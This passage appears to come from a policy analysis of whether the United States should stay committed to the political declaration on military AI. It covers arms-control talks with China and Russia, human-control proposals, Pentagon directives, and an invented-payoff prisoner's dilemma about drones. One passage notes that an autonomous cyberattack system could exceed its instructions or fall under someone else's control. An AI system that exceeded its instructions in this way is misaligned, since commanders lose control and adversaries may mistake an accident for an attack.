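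The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points and does not mention AI or human control. In the last point, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but they give no date or agenda for it.

AI could still come up in the talks. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes how few of the older arrangements for managing nuclear risks still work. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome. The paper suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain might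 be easier to reach than agreements on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI. Joining the US and China in a version of the Lima statement would require little change to Russia's existing position on human control, but Russia would probably resist any attempt to define the term.

### What would give the statements effect

Melanie Sisson, an American researcher at the Washington think tank Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese researcher who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, have proposed ways to make these promises more specific. Brookings published their paper, *Advancing human control of military AI*, in September 2026, before the Washington summit. Both researchers have taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) sets out their main ideas.

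Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang proposes red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. These rules name specific targets and actions, so officials could write them into orders far more easily than a ban on autonomy in "major" actions.

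Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. A shared definition would probably do the most to strengthen the Lima statement. The red lines would change nothing in the false-warning case, because the AI neither launched a weapon nor attacked a command system, but a definition could help if it required people to check a warning independently before acting on it. The definition will be hard to negotiate, however; Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that unofficial talks on a shared glossary of AI terms had produced no agreed version, and that the American side did not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

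The last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries that one country's automated cyber defenses might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. With a hotline, the first government could say that the action was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such crisis lines work with Beijing. Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the existing line during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. According to Freeman, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response. She says this can take days, but the president had only minutes in the false-warning case.

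Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on later that month resembles Jiang's hotline, but Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

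## Does the rivals' absence weaken the case for US commitment?

### Where the United States stands

The Political Declaration's plenary meetings and working groups "stopped" when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Just Security's February 2026 analysis, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn from the declaration or reaffirmed it since then.

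American diplomats have since passed up good opportunities to mention the declaration. In October 2025 they told a UN committee that the United States sets the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI", in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). The United States' *Explanation of vote* on that autumn's military AI resolution cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles as proof. The delegation also welcomed engagement with other countries "outside the UN", but did not name the declaration, which is that kind of engagement. Trump did not name it either in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set AI policy for the armed forces and intelligence agencies in June.

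The Pentagon rule closest to the declaration is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which requires senior reviews of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, and Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it again. The Pentagon had published no update by late September, according to a Xinhua report by 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, which relays The Washington Post, and no new version seems to have appeared since.

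The memorandum is closer to the declaration than its tone suggests. Trump complains of "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to deployment, but he also wants military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing, trained personnel and accountable commanders. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is nearly the same as the declaration's measure on safeguards.

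Other US decisions suggest a weaker commitment. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers in January 2026 to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. In September, American and Russian diplomats cut passages from the Geneva draft that would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably and humans to review targets chosen by AI. Several of these passages resembled the Pentagon's own directive, according to 谭. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants operating by October 2027. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to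 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Written US policy still roughly matches the ten measures, though the new directive could change that. The United States has done worse on its separate promise to keep talking to the other endorsing states.

### The argument for leaving

The argument for leaving the declaration has two premises: China and Russia have not accepted its measures, and those measures slow down or limit American forces. If both are true, the United States is putting itself at a disadvantage to its rivals.

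No official or scholar seems to have publicly called for withdrawal on these grounds. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, came closest. In The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, he called the endorsing states a "hodgepodge" and pointed out that the countries with the most worrying military uses of AI had not joined. But he also called the State Department's effort commendable and saw its purpose as sharing information. In his memorandum, Trump states both premises in general terms. He accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and blames earlier administrations' rules for slow adoption, but his remedy was to rewrite the Pentagon's rules.

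The declaration does not bind China or Russia, but this weakens the case for US commitment less than it seems to, because the declaration does not legally bind the United States either. The difference is that 58 governments have made a political promise and China and Russia have not. China has made some similar promises in its own papers, though nobody can verify that either China or the United States is keeping its promises.

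The second premise is much weaker. Many of the measures describe what the Pentagon already does, so leaving the declaration would not speed up any weapon while Directive 3000.09 still required the same reviews. The Pentagon can also loosen the directive without leaving the declaration. In any case, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was complying. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, as saying "we can't comment on any particular weapon systems".

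The Pentagon's main dispute over limits on military AI in 2026 was with a supplier, the AI company Anthropic. Liang writes that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Leaving the declaration would not have helped settle that dispute.

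A better version of the argument is that the same promise could constrain the United States more than China or Russia, though again nobody prominent seems to have made it about this declaration. Members of Congress, allied parliaments and journalists can hold a government to a published promise even if it has no legal force, and officials who expect this may add reviews or delay a weapon. China and Russia are less exposed to this pressure because few people there can publicly challenge the armed forces.

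Directive 3000.09 shows how a nonstatutory policy can move toward becoming law. The Pentagon can now rewrite the directive on its own, but in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make its review process and its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" statutory. Two days later Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the directive in a hurry (Gallego 2026).

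The declaration is a poor tool for this kind of pressure because a senator who wants to stop a weapon can find stronger, more specific wording in the Pentagon's own directive. The risk to the United States is small, and a formal exit would give critics something new to quote.

### An example with invented numbers

Rivals' behavior matters for some kinds of restraint and not for others. The following example shows the difference using invented payoffs.

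Suppose the United States and a rival are each about to field a new attack drone. Each scores 10 points if both do what a measure asks. The first decision is whether to test the drone properly. A country that skips testing gets its drones to the front sooner, so it gains 2 points and the other side loses 2. But it also loses 5 points on average because some untested drones crash or attack its own troops.

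The second decision is whether the drone must wait for a human to approve each strike. Drones that don't wait are faster. If a country drops the approval step, it gains 3 points and the other side loses 5.

| US decision | US score if the rival does the same as the measure asks | US score if the rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Test the drone | 10 | 8 |
| Skip testing | 7 | 5 |
| Wait for human approval | 10 | 5 |
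| Strike without approval | 13 | 8 |

The rival's decision changes the American score, but the United States does better by testing whichever choice the rival makes.

Human approval is different, because the United States scores 3 points more by not waiting for it, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both countries drop the approval step and score 8 each, although they would have scored 10 each by keeping it. If only the United States waits, it scores 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

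Waiting makes sense only as part of a deal, and each side would need to see whether the other was keeping it. If the two countries faced this decision repeatedly, a country that cheated would gain 3 points a round until its rival noticed and also stopped waiting. After that, the cheater would be 2 points worse off each round than if the deal had held, so two such rounds would wipe out one round's gain. But cheating could be hard to notice, because whether a drone waits might depend on a software setting that satellite photos can't show.

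At the A Coruña summit the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments' whole position on military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn. That is a good description of limits on weapons. It fits most of the declaration's measures badly:

| Measures | Does the benefit depend on rivals? |
|---|---|
| Testing, training, defined uses, auditable documentation, safeguards, less unintended bias | Mostly no, because they make a country's own systems work better |
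| Lawful use | No, because the laws of war apply with or without the declaration |
| Principles, appropriate care | Hardly, because they are too general to cost much |
| Senior oversight | Partly, because it can stop a bad weapon but takes time |

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, make a similar point in their CFR article. They write that armed forces are mainly trying to learn how to use AI "safely and effectively", much as they did with earlier technologies. Armed forces with that aim would want to do most of the things in the first row even if nobody else did.

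Senator Gallego's concerns suggest that a failure could do more damage than in the example. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility that adversaries would deliberately cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American basing and overflight rights (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). If adversaries might do this, having a hostile rival is a reason for more testing.

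The result for testing depends on the numbers, however. If a failure lost only 1 point, skipping the tests would be the better choice. This could be true of a cheap surveillance drone that flies over empty ground, and the Autonomous Warfare Command will presumably buy many cheap systems. The declaration allows for this because it calls for "appropriate and rigorous" testing and lets each state decide how much is enough. Some safeguards could also create weaknesses in battle. For example, an enemy could jam a radio link that lets an operator switch off a drone, but the declaration permits automatic safeguards instead.

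None of the ten measures requires states to have a human approve each strike or to give up a type of weapon. The text omits nearly all the restraints that would create a prisoner's dilemma, so the rivals' absence is a poor reason for the US to stop following it.

### The arguments for staying

The United States could follow the Declaration's measures without endorsing it, so the case for staying has to show that the public commitment adds something. The absence of China and Russia weakens the case for that commitment more than it weakens the case for following the measures.

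The most practical argument for US commitment is that endorsing states can learn from one another without China's cooperation. The State Department said in a November 2023 release that the declaration laid the foundation for "sharing best practices, expert-level exchanges, and capacity-building activities". At the plenary in March 2024, Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal agreed to chair working groups alongside the United States, according to Akin Gump. Countries that may fight side by side have good reason to know how each other's drones behave after losing contact with an operator.

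The objection is that the declaration's capacity-building work has stopped and that other groups could do it. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits could take it over. NATO could do the same for its members, but Austria and Bahrain don't belong to it. On balance, capacity-building is the best argument for staying, but only if the United States restarts the meetings, because allies learn nothing from an endorsement alone.

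A second argument is that the declaration could create norms that holdouts later accept. The Pentagon's news service described it in 2023 as part of an effort to build "strong norms", according to Vergun. An American-led declaration of 2016 on the export and use of armed drones, which China, Russia, India and Israel did not join, is a precedent. Horowitz said at the time, in Defense News' *White House rolls out armed drone declaration*, that the United States could use that declaration to influence other states gradually, "particularly if they seek US UAV platforms" (American drones).

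This gives Washington some influence over its customers, but China and Russia build their own drones. Montgomery's complaint about who is missing therefore stands, since the declaration cannot restrain governments that have not endorsed it. Washington has better prospects with India, Israel and Saudi Arabia, which buy American weapons and which The Blaze lists among the countries that had not endorsed. Even with them, Washington would have to make the declaration part of its arms sales, and the November 2023 revision removed the line about exports.

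China might still endorse the declaration, but the evidence so far is discouraging. According to Just Security, China refused to endorse the 2024 Seoul Blueprint mainly because of its passage on human involvement in nuclear decisions. The US declaration no longer included its own sentence on nuclear weapons by November 2023, and China still did not endorse it.

In the same Defense News article, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, worried that the drone declaration would hurt American industry. Its standards were lower than those in US export law, so American companies would have to meet higher standards than their competitors. The AI declaration leaves a similar gap between American rules and everyone else's. But the stricter American rules are the Pentagon's own, and they would still apply if the United States left the declaration.

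The reputational argument is that a published standard makes bad conduct easier to criticize. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), the United States hoped to define irresponsible state behavior "in far more granular detail" than the first REAIM document did. A government that fielded a badly tested weapon could then face criticism for ignoring a standard that dozens of other governments had accepted.

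China and Russia can reply that they never accepted the declaration, and Russia already rejects the idea that Western states should decide what counts as responsible. For now, the declaration puts pressure mainly on Washington. When American diplomats weakened the Geneva draft in September, Chinese state media circulated The Washington Post's account of it within a day. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States also stayed away from the UN's first meeting on military AI in June 2026. The declaration would be more useful against rivals if the United States were visibly keeping to it.

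The last argument, which has no obvious advocate, is that the declaration could serve as a basis for talks with Beijing. Recent events count against it. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that planned talks on AI would look for ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. By November, he was describing an agreement with China on human control of military decisions. Washington and Beijing got that far without the declaration, as they had with the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

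American negotiators could still borrow from the declaration's measures on testing and safeguards, because China now asks for similar measures in its own papers. They would probably do better not to mention the declaration by name.

### Replacing the declaration

Some people would rather see the United States and China deal with each other directly. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said at an event in Beijing in mid-2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. According to Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, Geiss wanted Washington and Beijing to discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. At the same event, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, said the two countries should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe.

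A direct agreement suits a prisoner's dilemma because each side can make its restraint conditional on the other's. The declaration has no such conditions. But Geiss's moratorium would need thresholds that both militaries accept and a way to detect violations, and neither exists yet. Trust is also low in Washington. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May that even an AI dialogue with China would probably involve intellectual property theft, although Senators Andy Kim and James Lankford, one from each party, were open to talks.

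Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write that some contributors to UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2025 report on military AI thought initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could fragment the discussion and undermine more inclusive efforts. Guterres recommended a dedicated process open to all states. Such a process would meet China's demand for broad participation and address the complaint that Washington wrote the declaration on its own.

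The UN route is unlikely to produce firm rules soon. Participants at the June 2026 meeting discussed options ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, but agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful. Klare reports that Russia was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures. The Trump administration rejects any UN control of AI. It went into the November review conference in Geneva asking for five years to develop non-binding guidelines on autonomous weapons, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026).

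The United States already has a set of non-binding guidelines that dozens of governments have endorsed. It could still restart the declaration's working groups alongside a moratorium with China or a UN process, neither of which would replace the groups' work on testing and training. The declaration competes with such agreements mainly for officials' time. No verifiable deal with China on human control is currently available. If Washington had to choose between such a deal and the declaration, the deal would be worth more because it could reduce a danger that the United States cannot remove by itself.
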